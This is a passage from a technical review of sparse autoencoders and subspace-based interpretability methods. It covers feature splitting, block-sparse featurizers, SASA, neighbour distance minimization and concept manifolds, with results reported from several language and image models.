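Two other findings besides the calendar circles support this objection. On two-dimensional maps of large dictionaries, directions with related meanings lie close together. Larger autoencoders also tend to replace one direction with several neighbouring ones that have narrower meanings. The correlations between all pairs of features already fix this arrangement, except for an overall rotation, which is one possible reply to the objection. But the correlations then contain all the interesting structure, and the superposition hypothesis does not explain them. The word-list autoencoder of Prieto and colleagues suggests why January lies next to December, but it does not explain how a model comes to calculate with the months.

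### Why a dictionary of directions splits features

Feature splitting is the spreading of one feature over several dictionary entries. Geometry can make it unavoidable for a feature that fills a plane. Suppose the feature's values form a circle of radius 1 and the autoencoder may use only one direction per input. For each point on the circle, the best it can do is choose the direction whose line passes closest and scale it to reach the nearest point on that line. If N directions are evenly spaced, neighbouring lines are 180°/N apart. The error is largest for a point midway between neighbouring lines, which is 90°/N from each and has an error of sin(90°/N).

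| Largest error allowed | Directions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.05 | 32 |
| 0.025 | 63 |

Halving the error roughly doubles the number of directions needed. An ordinary sparse autoencoder needs twice as many, because its coefficients cannot be negative and each direction can therefore represent points on only one side of the circle. If two directions can be active at once and coefficients can have either sign, two perpendicular directions reproduce every point exactly.

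Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. If at most k directions may be active at once and k is smaller than d, the number of directions N must satisfy

N ≥ C·(t/ε)^((d−k)/k).

Here d is the dimension of the feature's subspace, not of the whole activation space. The feature's contribution to the activation has length t, and ε is the largest error allowed, so t/ε measures the relative precision. The constant C is positive and depends on d, k and how widely the feature's values are spread. The theorem assumes that the values of length t fill at least a small patch of the sphere of radius t in the subspace, and that ε is small compared with the patch.

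The proof compares areas. Any k directions span a subspace of at most k dimensions, and the points of the sphere within ε of that subspace form a thin band whose area is at most a constant times (ε/t)^(d−k). There are at most k·N^k ways to choose up to k of the N directions, and the bands from all these choices must together cover the patch. So N^k must be at least a constant times (t/ε)^(d−k), and taking the k-th root gives the theorem.

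The exponent determines how quickly the bound rises as the permitted error falls. Each time the error halves, the bound grows by the following factor:

| Dimension of the feature | 1 active direction | 2 active | 3 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | no growth | no growth |
| 3 | 4 | 1.4 | no growth |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 32 | 4 | 2 |

Once k reaches d, the problem disappears, because one set of d directions can form a basis of the subspace and so reproduce every value of the feature exactly.

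The theorem's bound has little relevance to days of the week unless the model also represents the times between them, because seven isolated points on a circle do not fill a patch of it, and seven directions reproduce them exactly. It is more relevant to continuous quantities such as age or colour. The limit k is also rarely as tight as in the example. The autoencoders that Dalili and Mahdavi trained on GPT2-small had about 60 to 240 directions active per token, and representing a circle takes only a few of them. The bound matters when many features must share the active directions, or when one feature has a high dimension.

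When the limit on active directions is tight, an autoencoder can split a high-dimensional feature into many more directions, as Dalili and Mahdavi found in an experiment with artificial data. They made each input by adding up four features, with dimensions from 1 to 16, and trained TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients and set the rest to zero. With 64 active directions per input, the autoencoder used about 32 directions for each 16-dimensional feature. A basis needs two directions per dimension when coefficients cannot be negative, so the autoencoder hardly split its features at this limit. With 32 active directions, it used about 647 for each 16-dimensional feature, and the share of the variance it explained within the feature's subspace fell from 93% to 47%. Four-dimensional features took about 8 directions in both cases.

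### Why the penalty favours extra directions

Splitting a feature into more directions than a basis needs can reduce an autoencoder's training loss, even when the basis is enough to reconstruct the feature. The loss includes an ℓ1 penalty, which is a weight λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. For example, a point at 45° on a circle of radius 1 needs coefficients of about 0.71 on each of two perpendicular basis directions, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. A third direction that points straight at the point needs a single coefficient of 1, which reduces the penalty to λ.

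With λ = 0.1 and a loss equal to half the squared error plus the penalty, the best coefficients are 0.1 below their exact values, because shrinking them by that amount reduces the penalty more than it increases the error term. The loss is then 0.131 with the basis and 0.095 with the third direction. The third direction lowers the loss for points near 45°, although it doesn't expand what the dictionary can represent.

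Dalili and Mahdavi prove that this happens in any subspace of two or more dimensions, if the feature's values are spread evenly over the sphere and λ is less than t/√d. The average loss falls when any direction in the subspace is added, unless it is a basis vector or its opposite. They also prove that if a dictionary contains a basis and some spare copies of its vectors, turning one copy slightly towards the sum of the basis vectors lowers the loss, so the dictionary is not even a local optimum.

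This second result holds only for the ℓ1 penalty, and it assumes that every input gets the best possible coefficients, which a trained encoder may not find. A TopK autoencoder limits the number of active directions but does not penalize the size of their coefficients. Dalili and Mahdavi do not claim that training one must produce a fragmented dictionary.

Engels and colleagues had already seen the effect in a small experiment with points on a circle. An autoencoder with two directions had a sparsity loss of 1.93, compared with about 1.27 for one with ten. When they trained the larger autoencoder from different random starting points, its directions spread around the circle in different positions, with almost the same loss. One would expect this lack of convergence if autoencoders were dividing up a plane.

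### Splitting in trained autoencoders

By Dalili and Mahdavi's criteria, 77 directions in the published autoencoder for Mistral 7B respond selectively to the names of months. The twelve that contribute most around the circle of months account for only 28% of the group's activity. Some of the 77 may represent things that accompany month names, such as date formats, so they are not necessarily all pieces of one feature. The researchers also grouped each autoencoder's directions by cosine similarity. The median cluster had 1.67 times as many directions as main dimensions in Mistral 7B, and 2.18 times as many in GPT2-small. By this measure, redundancy is common but mostly modest. To address this, Dalili and Mahdavi propose an autoencoder called SASA, whose units are subspaces.

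Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied the problem more directly. A concept manifold is the set of points that a feature's values trace in activation space, which may be curved but still lies in some flat subspace. They distinguish three ways in which an autoencoder can represent one:

- In capture, a small fixed group of directions spans the subspace, and the same group reconstructs every point.
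- In shattering, different directions cover different regions and are rarely active together.
- In dilution, the active directions overlap from point to point, but no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that an ideal sparse decoder can capture a manifold if reconstruction is accurate and the dictionary contains a suitable set of spanning directions that overlap little with one another and with the rest of the dictionary. In practice, capture depends on the number of active directions. The researchers trained TopK autoencoders on sparse mixtures of 48 artificial manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices. Capture was best with about four active directions. The manifolds shattered with fewer and were diluted with many more.

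They also tested a real model, using one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and concepts such as colours, temperatures and years. They trained five types of autoencoder with between 64 and 256 active directions. For each manifold, they selected directions one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. If the autoencoders captured the manifolds, the explained variance should have levelled off once the number of directions reached the dimension of the subspace. It levelled off well beyond that point, which indicates dilution. Some directions responded to the last digit of a year, and others carried information about the decade. Only one of the five types was the standard ℓ1 design, so the ℓ1 penalty is probably not the only cause of the dilution.

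These results also cast doubt on the way Engels and colleagues searched for circles, which relied on cosine similarity. Directions that form a good basis for a subspace can be perpendicular, and directions that cover distant parts of a manifold need not be similar either, so cosine similarity can miss both. Bhalla and colleagues took the three most relevant directions for each of three manifolds and tried to recover the groups with five measures. Cosine similarity failed, and the two best measures were based on which directions were active together. One was the probability that one direction is active given that another is. The other was an Ising model, a method from physics that estimates how strongly two directions promote or suppress each other's activity after removing the influence of all the others.

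The test used only nine directions, but the Ising model was also used to search a whole autoencoder, where it recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Multidimensional features may therefore have seemed scarce in Mistral 7B partly because of how the earlier study clustered its directions. Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call this kind of recovery unreliable, because many directions respond to a mixture of things.

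Splitting a common feature across more dictionary entries also leaves fewer entries for rare features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as dividing N dictionary entries among features. They assume that the i-th most common feature has frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that a feature's loss falls as n^−β when it is given n entries. When β is small, returns diminish slowly, so a feature keeps absorbing entries.

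If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so the share of entries that find a new feature falls towards zero. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, a dictionary ten times as large would find only about 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation, a single very common manifold with a small β was enough to limit an autoencoder with 100 million entries to only 3 million features.

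Which case applies depends on the shape of the features. When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on points from a circle of fixed radius, the loss kept falling slightly as the number of directions rose from 4 to 8 and then 24. On hollow spheres in higher dimensions, the loss could keep falling past 10,000 directions before it levelled off. But when the points' distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two directions per dimension, as if the autoencoder had learned a basis.

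A likely reason is that each unit of a standard autoencoder switches on when the activation passes a threshold along some direction. On a circle of fixed radius, such a threshold can select a short arc. If the radius varies, the same threshold excludes weak examples in the middle of the arc and includes strong ones far to the side. Dalili and Mahdavi's second proof avoids this problem by assuming ideal coefficients.

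The calendar features that Engels and colleagues found do vary in intensity, which Michaud and colleagues consider the strongest argument against runaway splitting in practice. They also looked for near-duplicate directions in autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, because thousands of entries on one low-dimensional manifold would have to be very similar, but they found few. In one of the autoencoders, between 10 and 100 directions had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour, but that neighbour was never active in the cases they examined. An autoencoder for an image model had many more near-duplicates, although these could be copies, which the ℓ1 penalty does little to prevent. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real autoencoders lose rare features in this way, because nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes of the features in a language model.

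## Methods that learn subspaces from activations

When a sparse autoencoder splits a feature over many directions, researchers have to find those directions afterwards and work out how they are related. Three recent methods learn subspaces from the start. Block-sparse featurizers and SASA, Dalili and Mahdavi's autoencoder, keep the large dictionary but make each entry a small subspace. Neighbour distance minimization divides the whole activation space into perpendicular subspaces without using a dictionary.

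### Block-sparse featurizers

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, model an activation y as a sum of contributions from a few subspaces:

y = U₁z₁ + U₂z₂ + … + noise, with most of the zᵢ equal to zero.

The columns of Uᵢ form an orthonormal basis of subspace i, and zᵢ lists the b coordinates of a point in it. A block-sparse featurizer learns a dictionary of such blocks and lets only s of them be active on any input. It processes an activation in four steps:

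1. The encoder, a learned matrix, turns the activation into b coordinates for every block.
2. The featurizer computes the length ‖zᵢ‖ of each block's list of coordinates.
3. It keeps the s blocks with the greatest lengths and sets all others to zero.
4. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the remaining coordinates, as in an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

Training reduces the squared reconstruction error. With b = 1, the method is a TopK autoencoder whose coefficients can have either sign.

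Selecting blocks by length makes the choice of basis within a block irrelevant. Suppose b = 2 and s = 1, and two blocks have coordinates (3, 4) and (4.5, 0). Their lengths are 5 and 4.5, so the featurizer keeps the first block. If we rotate that block's basis so that its first vector points along the block's contribution, the coordinates become (5, 0), but the length is still 5 and the featurizer keeps the same block. A rule that picked the largest single coordinate would choose the second block before the rotation and the first block after it. Block-sparse featurizers also keep the signs of the coordinates, because setting negative coordinates to zero, as standard autoencoders do, would make the result depend on the basis. For example, reversing both basis vectors turns (3, 4) into (−3, −4), which would then become (0, 0).

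Fel and colleagues also work out when this kind of sparsity is the right one. Suppose that each block is active with probability π, that the coordinates of an active block are equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of radius R, and that the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². For a known dictionary, the most probable coordinates minimize

½‖y − ΣUᵢzᵢ‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), where λ = σ² log(((1 − π)/π) × volume of the ball).

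The penalty for an active block is λ whether it uses one coordinate or all b. On a circle, a point at 45° therefore incurs no larger penalty than a point on an axis, which removes the ℓ1 penalty's incentive to add a third direction. The volume of the ball scales as Rᵇ, so a larger block normally has to reduce the error by more to be worth activating.

Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard in general, and Fel and colleagues approximate it in three ways:

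- The vanilla variant learns the encoder and decoder separately and keeps the s longest blocks.
- The Grassmannian variant forces each block's directions to be orthonormal and uses the same matrix for encoding and decoding, so that zᵢ = γUᵢᵀy, where γ is a single learned number that all blocks share.
- The group-lasso variant replaces the fixed number of active blocks with a threshold θᵢ. It multiplies a block's coordinates by 1 − θᵢ/‖zᵢ‖, or by zero if that is negative, and adds a penalty on the blocks' lengths to the training loss. With a threshold of 2, (3, 4) shrinks to (1.8, 2.4), and any block shorter than 2 switches off.

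In the Grassmannian variant, block i contributes γUᵢUᵢᵀy, which is γ times the projection of the activation y onto the block's subspace. The length that determines whether the block is active is γ times the length of that projection. Everything the featurizer computes therefore depends on Uᵢ only through the projector UᵢUᵢᵀ, so each block is a point on the Grassmannian Gr(b,d). In the other two variants, rotating a block's basis still changes nothing, but stretching one decoder direction and shrinking the matching encoder coordinate changes the length that determines whether the block is active, while leaving its contribution the same. These variants therefore learn a subspace together with a scale for its directions.

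### Recovering known shapes

To test recovery, Fel and colleagues created 128 artificial features in a 128-dimensional space. Half were line segments, and the rest were curved shapes such as circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each activation was the sum of four features chosen at random. Together, the features need nearly 240 dimensions, so their subspaces have to overlap. After training, the researchers matched each feature to the block whose activity best predicted its presence and measured R², the share of the variance in the feature's true contribution that the block reproduced.

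The three variants scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the 0.99 possible when the true subspaces are known. A TopK autoencoder scored about 0.53, even though the researchers let it combine as many of its best-fitting directions as the feature had dimensions. Allowing negative coordinates also seems to help. SMixAE, a similar method by another researcher, rose from 0.71 to 0.85 when Fel and colleagues made this change and chose its blocks separately for each input.

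In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) repeated the test with the Grassmannian variant. They gave the ordinary autoencoder more help by grouping its directions into candidate subspaces after training, using statistics on which directions were active together. They also made a second dataset in which some features tended to occur together.

| Method | Mean R², independent features | Mean R², correlated features |
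|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Autoencoder, single directions | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Autoencoder, grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Autoencoder, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Grouping closes most of the gap when features are independent. It works less well on correlated features because it can combine two features that occur together into one. Real features tend to occur together, so the right-hand column is more relevant. The best grouping method scores 0.59 there, compared with 0.77 for blocks. Blocks therefore have an advantage in this test, but a much smaller one than a comparison with single directions suggests.

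The blocks' score of 0.77 is also well below the figures from Fel and colleagues, which may be partly because they reported each method at its best settings. The rest of the difference seems to come from features that no single block recovers.

### When blocks split a feature

Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten featurizers that differed only in their random starting points. Line segments, spheres, helices and tori nearly always ended up in one block, but other shapes did so only in some runs. Every feature fitted into one block in at least one run, so none was too complicated for the method. When a feature split, it nearly always took exactly two blocks. Changing the number of blocks to 128 or 512 did not prevent splitting, and allowing more than four active blocks made it worse, with every feature splitting when eight were allowed.

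When an ordinary autoencoder splits a feature, the resulting directions tend to cover different regions of it, whereas two blocks that share a feature tend to cover nearly perpendicular parts of its subspace. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs of blocks through training. The two blocks began to specialize in the feature at about the same time, and their overlap rose to about twice the random baseline before falling almost to zero. The researchers say they do not fully understand the process, but they guess that both blocks first learn the feature's strongest axes, and that each is then trained mainly on the inputs where it is active, which reinforces the differences between them.

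Two learned blocks can each hold half of one feature and still have an overlap near zero, so comparing blocks by their angles can make them look unrelated. Checking which blocks are active on the same inputs helps, but the halves of a split feature are active together less often than one might expect, because the limit on active blocks discourages using two for one feature.

Jerpelea and Ananthram's remedy, Tournament Top-K, changes how the featurizer selects blocks. It goes through the blocks from longest to shortest until it has accepted s of them, skipping any block whose subspace overlaps by more than 0.1 with that of an accepted block and crediting the accepted block with a win. The overlap measure counts only the directions that the blocks actually use. Two blocks that share a feature can then no longer each reconstruct part of it on the same input, so each has to learn to reconstruct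 the whole feature, and their subspaces grow more alike. Once their overlap passes 0.5, the method keeps the block with more wins for that feature and permanently excludes the other. The rule starts only after about 16 passes through the data, because many blocks that overlap early in training later settle on different features.

On the correlated dataset, Tournament Top-K raised the share of well-recovered curved features from 77% to 90%. But the rule treats two overlapping blocks on the same input as competing for one feature. In a real network, related concepts may overlap and be present together, in which case the rule would suppress one of them.

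The synthetic data fit the method's assumption that each activation is a sum of low-dimensional shapes in flat subspaces. Jerpelea and Ananthram's featurizer could activate exactly four blocks, the true number of features, and its three-dimensional blocks were just large enough for the largest shapes. A high score under these conditions shows that training can find this structure where it exists, but is no evidence that language or image models have it. The splitting is more informative because it happens even under conditions that suit the method. Fel and colleagues themselves suspect that blocks are the wrong assumption for language and video, where features may be hierarchical or develop over time.

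Splitting also occurs in real models. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained featurizers on two image models, DINOv3 and CLIP, and found most features spread over several blocks, so they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect. Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, used labelled objects to reduce this splitting. Before training, they set each block to the main directions of one object category, such as baseball gloves. They then used losses that trained blocks to respond to the object and to reconstruct how it differed from the background. A language model judged that 93.4% of pairs of image regions that strongly activated the same block shared a specific meaning. The figure was 67.9% when they kept the object-based losses but left out the special starting point and an automatic adjustment of the loss weights. This fits the idea that blocks settle on features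 early in training and rarely move afterwards. The method requires someone to choose and label the categories, although it also did somewhat better on categories left out of the guidance.

### Describing an image model in fewer bits

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Fel and colleagues asked which dictionary gives the shortest description of its activations. They trained 288 featurizers on the last layer of DINOv3, which produces a 768-dimensional activation for each patch of an image. Larger blocks always improved the reconstruction, so they could not choose the best block size from reconstruction error alone.

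The description length counts the bits needed to specify which blocks are active, their coordinates and the remaining error, plus a share of the bits needed to describe the dictionary. Each Grassmannian block adds b(d−b) numbers to the dictionary, which is the dimension of Gr(b,d). The saving over an ordinary autoencoder comes mostly from using fewer bits to specify what is active. Specifying 8 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 81 bits. If each block has three dimensions, an ordinary autoencoder needs 24 active directions out of 12,288 for the same coordinates, and specifying those takes about 247 bits.

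Fel and colleagues compared the descriptions at an accuracy of R² = 0.8, which was enough to keep DINOv3's activations useful for classifying and segmenting images, although estimating depth required about 0.9. Grassmannian blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and level of sparsity, and the best blocks had two to four dimensions. For vanilla blocks, the best size was between one and three dimensions, so the case for subspaces is weaker there. Each comparison held the number of units fixed, which gave the blocks more directions, though the measure penalizes the extra ones. Description length changes little near the best block size, and Fel and colleagues are more confident that blocks shorten descriptions than they are in any exact block size.

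### How many dimensions a feature has

A block with 16 dimensions may use only a few of them. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun estimated how many using the stable rank, which is a block's total variation divided by the variation along its strongest direction. It is 1 if the block uses a single direction and 16 if it uses all its dimensions equally. In DINOv3, the average levelled off between two and four. They conclude that most concepts in the model have two to four dimensions, and find this unsurprising because images are projections of a three-dimensional world.

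The number of dimensions a block appears to use depends heavily on the measure. Directions with little variation hardly affect the stable rank, but they count for more in the effective rank, which is calculated from the entropy of the variances. By effective rank, 16-dimensional vanilla and Grassmannian blocks used 60–66% of their dimensions, or about ten, while group-lasso blocks used about three.

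A block also need not contain exactly one feature. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that three-dimensional blocks absorbed up to three separate line segments. Such a block could have a stable rank of three without containing any multidimensional feature. They tried to avoid this by mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but features settled into blocks of the wrong size early in training, and none of their four selection rules fixed the problem. The range "two to four" therefore reasonably summarizes how DINOv3's blocks vary, but it does not yet establish the dimension of the model's features.

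Fel and colleagues found that a single angle can take up many dimensions in InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Earlier researchers had found neurons in its first layers that each respond to curves at particular orientations, and researchers later used a sparse autoencoder to find directions for some orientations without such neurons. One 16-dimensional Grassmannian block stayed active for all these orientations. As a curve turned through 360°, the block's contribution traced a closed loop. Fel and colleagues split this loop into components that wind once, twice and three times around circles in separate planes. These components held 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, so a one-dimensional property occupied at least six dimensions.

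The component that winds twice returns to its starting point after 180°, which would explain why some of the known neurons respond equally to a curve and its reversal. To rule out noise, the researchers fed the block an input containing only the basic circle and random variation as strong as the rest of the signal. The second and third components then held only 0.04% each. Noise therefore doesn't explain the extra components, but a ring of separate neurons, each tuned to a narrow range of orientations, would also produce them. The test shows that one subspace can hold the whole family of curve detectors, but it doesn't show that the network treats the family as one unit.

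### Blocks and directions at equal cost

*Structuring Sparsity* deals mostly with images. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares three-dimensional blocks with single directions in MolmoAct2, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Both kinds of featurizer were trained on the same 52 million activations. The best block predicted quantities such as the gripper's state better than the best direction did, and removing a block changed the predicted movement more than removing a direction. Both results are partly due to size, because a block has three coordinates instead of one. Blocks of 16 dimensions had a mean stable rank of about 5.3, higher than in DINOv3.

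In a steering test, the model was instructed to pick up one of two objects. An automated search looked for a small set of features that, when changed, would send the robot towards the other object. Recovery is the share of the effect of replacing the full activations that the selected features reproduced in new scenes.

| Where the edit took place | Blocks edited | Coordinates in those blocks | Recovery with blocks | Directions edited | Recovery with directions |
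|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the object | 2.15 | 6.5 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Image | 20.40 | 61 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Final action | 1.00 | 3 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

Blocks give an analyst fewer units to inspect, at least for the first two edits, but each edit changes more coordinates. At the image stage, single directions recovered clearly more of the effect with about 36 coordinates than blocks did with 61.

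### SASA

SASA (Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders) selects blocks by length, as the vanilla variant does, but also controls how many dimensions each block uses. Dalili and Mahdavi multiply a block's encoder and decoder matrices to get the map from an activation to the block's contribution. The singular values of this map measure how strongly it passes on each direction. The training loss includes their sum, called the nuclear norm, which pushes weak directions towards zero while leaving strong ones largely intact. Another term trains coordinates that have not been active recently to reconstruct the remaining error.

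Dalili and Mahdavi prove that using a single block minimizes this loss for one idealized feature. They assume that the feature's values are spread evenly over a sphere of radius t in an m-dimensional subspace, that blocks have at least m dimensions, and that one block is active at a time. If the weight of the nuclear norm is positive and below t²/m, every global minimum assigns almost all inputs to one block, which spans exactly the feature's subspace. Any block that handles part of the sphere must still capture variation in all m directions, so dividing the sphere between two blocks would incur the penalty for those directions twice. The proof doesn't cover several features at once or show that training reaches a global minimum.

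The penalty controls dimension only partly. On artificial data with ten-dimensional blocks, it reduced the average effective rank of blocks for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, while blocks for eight-dimensional features stayed near 8. Effective rank here means the number of singular values needed to account for 90% of the sum of their squares. Even with the penalty, it is therefore not a reliable measure of a feature's dimension, since it averages about four for one-dimensional features.

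The main experiment used layer 7 of GPT2-small. SASA had 4,096 six-dimensional blocks, with 20 blocks active per token. The comparison autoencoders had the same total number of directions, with a target of 120 active per token. The tests focused on absorption, a failure in which the directions that normally signal a feature are inactive or weak and other directions carry the information instead. One test used the first letter of a word as the feature, and another used ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, colours and animals.

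| Measure | SASA | Best ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absorption, first letters | 11.3% | 21.7% |
| Mean absorption, concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Identifying the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Preserved predictions | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy of written explanations | 83.2% | 88.4% |

To measure preserved predictions, the researchers replaced GPT2-small's activations with the reconstructions. A score of 100% means the model predicts the next word as well as it does with its original activations, and 0% means it does no better than with zeros in their place. SASA lost 1.3% on this scale, about three to four times as much as the ordinary autoencoders. Its blocks were also harder to describe in a sentence, perhaps because one block can cover many related things. One block responded to days, months, seasons and years, with each category in its own region of the block.

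Dalili and Mahdavi tested whether a unit that detects weekdays can also be used to tell which weekday it is. They gave a linear classifier either one SASA block or up to six directions from an ordinary autoencoder. This comparison is fair in the number of coordinates and is probably SASA's best result. With 24 coordinates the gap was smaller, at 94.8% against 86.7%, so ordinary autoencoders contain much of the same information but spread it over more coordinates.

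The concept-family absorption test compares a whole six-dimensional block with single directions, which gives the block more room to account for a family. With two-dimensional blocks, family absorption rose to 43.4%, almost as high as for the best ordinary autoencoder. The first-letter test examines individual coordinates for all methods, and two-dimensional blocks still did well on it, with 13.9% absorption. But the ranking depends on the settings, since with 60 active directions instead of 120, one of the ordinary autoencoders had slightly less first-letter absorption than SASA.

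SASA reduces splitting without eliminating it. In Mistral 7B, eight SASA blocks responded selectively to month names, compared with 77 directions in the published autoencoder, and the two largest blocks accounted for 67% of the group's activity. Dalili and Mahdavi also tested whether the model uses the blocks that best detected months and weekdays. In repeated sentences such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on", they removed the block's subspace from the activation at the first "Monday". The probability that the model would continue with a weekday fell from 90.0% to 45.2%. For months, the probability fell from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing other blocks' subspaces or random ones left both probabilities above 84%. The model therefore uses what these blocks contain, but the controls do not show whether removing a well-chosen single direction would have had the same effect.

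### Neighbour distance minimization

Dictionary methods look for the few blocks that are active on each input. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) treats subspaces more like the variables of a computer program, which always exist but change their values. One subspace might store the previous word, which can be "the" or "under" but not both, so the features for different words are never active together. Huang and Hahn argue that a network can safely let such features overlap within one subspace, but should keep variables that change independently in perpendicular subspaces.

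Their method looks for perpendicular subspaces in which activations lie close to their neighbours. Imagine a three-dimensional space in which one variable has three possible directions in the horizontal plane and another varies along the vertical axis. Projected onto the horizontal plane, all activations lie on three lines, so most have a close neighbour. Projected onto a vertical plane, which mixes the two variables, they spread over the whole plane and lie further apart. The algorithm uses this difference:

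1. Rotate all activations with a d-by-d orthogonal matrix R and divide the new coordinates into small groups of equal size. Each group describes one subspace.
2. Within each subspace, find every activation's nearest neighbour.
3. Adjust R to reduce the average distance to these neighbours, and repeat.
4. At regular intervals, estimate the mutual information between subspaces, which measures how much one reveals about another. Merge two subspaces if it exceeds a threshold, and stop when no pair does.

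The method also has a statistical justification. The distance to the nearest neighbour roughly tracks entropy, and a rotation leaves the entropy of the whole space unchanged, so reducing the entropy inside the subspaces reduces the dependence between them. In a small artificial network that stored two groups of 20 mutually exclusive features in 12 dimensions, the method recovered the two groups almost perfectly, in six dimensions each.

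The resulting subspaces are perpendicular by construction, so the principal angles between them are always 90° and can't be used to tell how the concepts are related. This also limits the number of subspaces. Huang and Hahn started with groups of at least 32 dimensions, and GPT2-small's 768 dimensions have room for at most 24 of those.

For GPT2-small, Huang and Hahn relied on earlier work that had traced how the model handles two tasks, identifying who received something and which year comes later. They ran the model on an original and an altered input and swapped the activations in one subspace at a time. If a subspace stores the altered information, such as the previous word, most of the effect on the output should come from that subspace. They measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all subspaces contribute equally and close to 1 when one contributes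 nearly everything.

Over five tests, Huang and Hahn's method averaged 0.71, clearly above the 0.21 for random subspaces. Subspaces made by clustering the directions of a sparse autoencoder averaged 0.56. These averages combine the raw effects with versions that divide each effect by the subspace's dimension or variance. The method's advantage over the autoencoder clusters comes almost entirely from these adjustments. On the raw effects alone, the method averaged 0.69 and the clusters 0.68, and the clusters scored higher in two of the five tests. Huang and Hahn also report their method's results at its best settings.

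They then looked at which inputs produced similar activations in each subspace. In one layer, separate subspaces encoded the current word, the previous word, the position in the text and the general topic. These roles usually stayed the same across inputs. Some small subspaces had no clear interpretation.

Huang and Hahn gave the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B false statements, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and later asked it to complete the same sentence. The model repeated the false answer about 60% of the time. To disrupt the model's own knowledge, they took activations from a prompt with an invented name in both the statement and the sentence to complete. Inserting these activations into one 256-dimensional subspace raised the figure to 100%. The same subspace had no effect when they used a prompt with an invented name only in the statement, which disrupts copying from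 the text. A 64-dimensional subspace showed the opposite pattern. The model's own knowledge and the information it copies from the text thus seem to pass through different parts of the space, although nobody has traced the full mechanism in this model.

The method's subspaces have at least 32 dimensions, so it cannot isolate anything as small as a circle of weekdays. Huang and Hahn expect that models also store variables with few possible values, such as sentiment, in much smaller subspaces that the method's current partitions miss.

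## The view that flat subspaces are also too simple

The subspace containing a feature is flat, but the feature's values may lie only on a curve within it. Some researchers therefore treat the curve itself, called the concept manifold, as the unit of analysis. Others divide activation space into local regions, each with its own centre.

### Curves and their containers

The intrinsic dimension of a shape is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on it. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1, because one angle is enough, but its span, the smallest subspace that contains it, is a plane. A helix, the shape of a coiled spring, also has intrinsic dimension 1, but its span has three dimensions.

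A helix spans all of three-dimensional space, and so does a sphere or a solid cube. We therefore can't work out from the subspace alone which points the network uses, where a particular value lies, or how far apart two values are along the curve. Suppose the helix has radius 1 and rises by 0.5 with every turn. Two points a full turn apart are 0.5 apart in a straight line but 6.3 apart along the helix. For two points half a turn apart, the distances are 2.0 and 3.2. The first pair is closer in a straight line but twice as far apart along the curve. Projector overlap has the same limitation, since two curves that span the same subspace have an overlap of 1 even if they share no points.

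### Why a curve would bend

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) define a feature as a set of values with distances between them, such as the dates of the year and the number of days separating them. They scale the feature's part of each activation to length 1, treat the result as a point, and make two assumptions. The first is that there is a continuous one-to-one correspondence between values and points, so a cycle of values becomes a closed loop, however much it bends. The second is that the cosine similarity of nearby points depends smoothly on the squared distance between their values and falls as that distance grows.

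They prove from these assumptions that lengths along the curve are proportional to distances between values. Two unit vectors with cosine c are √(2 − 2c) apart. If c is about 1 − aδ² for two values a small distance δ apart, the vectors are about √(2a)·δ apart. Every short step along the curve is then √(2a) times the step between the values, and adding up the steps gives the theorem. Straight-line distances between remote points need not be proportional to the distances between their values.

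To test the prediction, the researchers linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest routes through the links. For dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, these lengths correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between the dates. Colours fitted a colour wheel only weakly. The years of the twentieth century in GPT2-small lay in almost perfect order, but recent years were further apart. Replacing each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, raised the correlation to 0.99. On this scale, 1989 and 1999 are 4.6 times as far apart as 1900 and 1910. But the researchers chose the logarithm after even spacing had failed, so the good fit supports the theory less than it would if they had predicted it in advance. They also had to reduce the text embeddings to a few principal components, and the components they discarded often also had clear structure.

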